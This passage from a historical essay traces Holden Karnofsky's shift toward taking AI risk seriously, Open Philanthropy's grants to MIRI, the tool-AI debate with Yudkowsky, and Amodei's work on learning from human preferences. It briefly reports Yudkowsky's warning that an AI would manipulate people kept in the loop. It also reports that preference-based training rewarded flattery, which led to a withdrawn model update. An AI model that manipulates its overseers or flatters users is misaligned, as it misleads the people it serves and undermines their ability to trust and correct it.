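Karnofsky had suspected that experts were unworried because they had good arguments, perhaps including his own. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he describes moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks, but had no concrete reasons for dismissing them. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or harshly criticize Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its warmer reception surprised him. By early 2015 he thought the danger was real.

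He did not drop the tool idea at once. The GiveWell overview of that August still described it as plausible that advanced AI not designed as an agent would arrive before agents did, and that this would change the situation for anyone preparing for agents. He reassessed the idea most fully in 2016, by which time reinforcement learning had made him doubt that tools would be easier to build. His later writing on AI risk deals with systems that aim at outcomes.

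Karnofsky also moved some way towards the institute's view on method. He wrote in 2016 that he used to be highly skeptical of attempts to improve the world by reasoning, without trying things and adjusting. He still valued experiment, but he had found many cases in the history of philanthropy in which people achieved a great deal mainly by thinking ahead.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would place a larger bet on AI risk that year than on its other causes. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research, $3.75 million over three years in 2017, and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. These grants reversed his 2012 advice, but they don't show that he had accepted Yudkowsky's case against tool AI. The 2017 grant followed a very positive outside review of one MIRI paper,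 on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists Amodei, who went on to build AI systems, as one of two science advisers who went with Karnofsky to the 2013 meeting. There he suggested that an AI could learn human values by explaining its output and asking people whether the steps made sense. Yudkowsky's reply to plans that relied on people in the loop was "You're doomed, it will manipulate you".

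In 2017 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, co-wrote a paper in which people repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a machine's behaviour. About 900 choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots. It made them far more helpful but also rewarded flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a model update in 2025. Each man had therefore foreseen part of the result. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.
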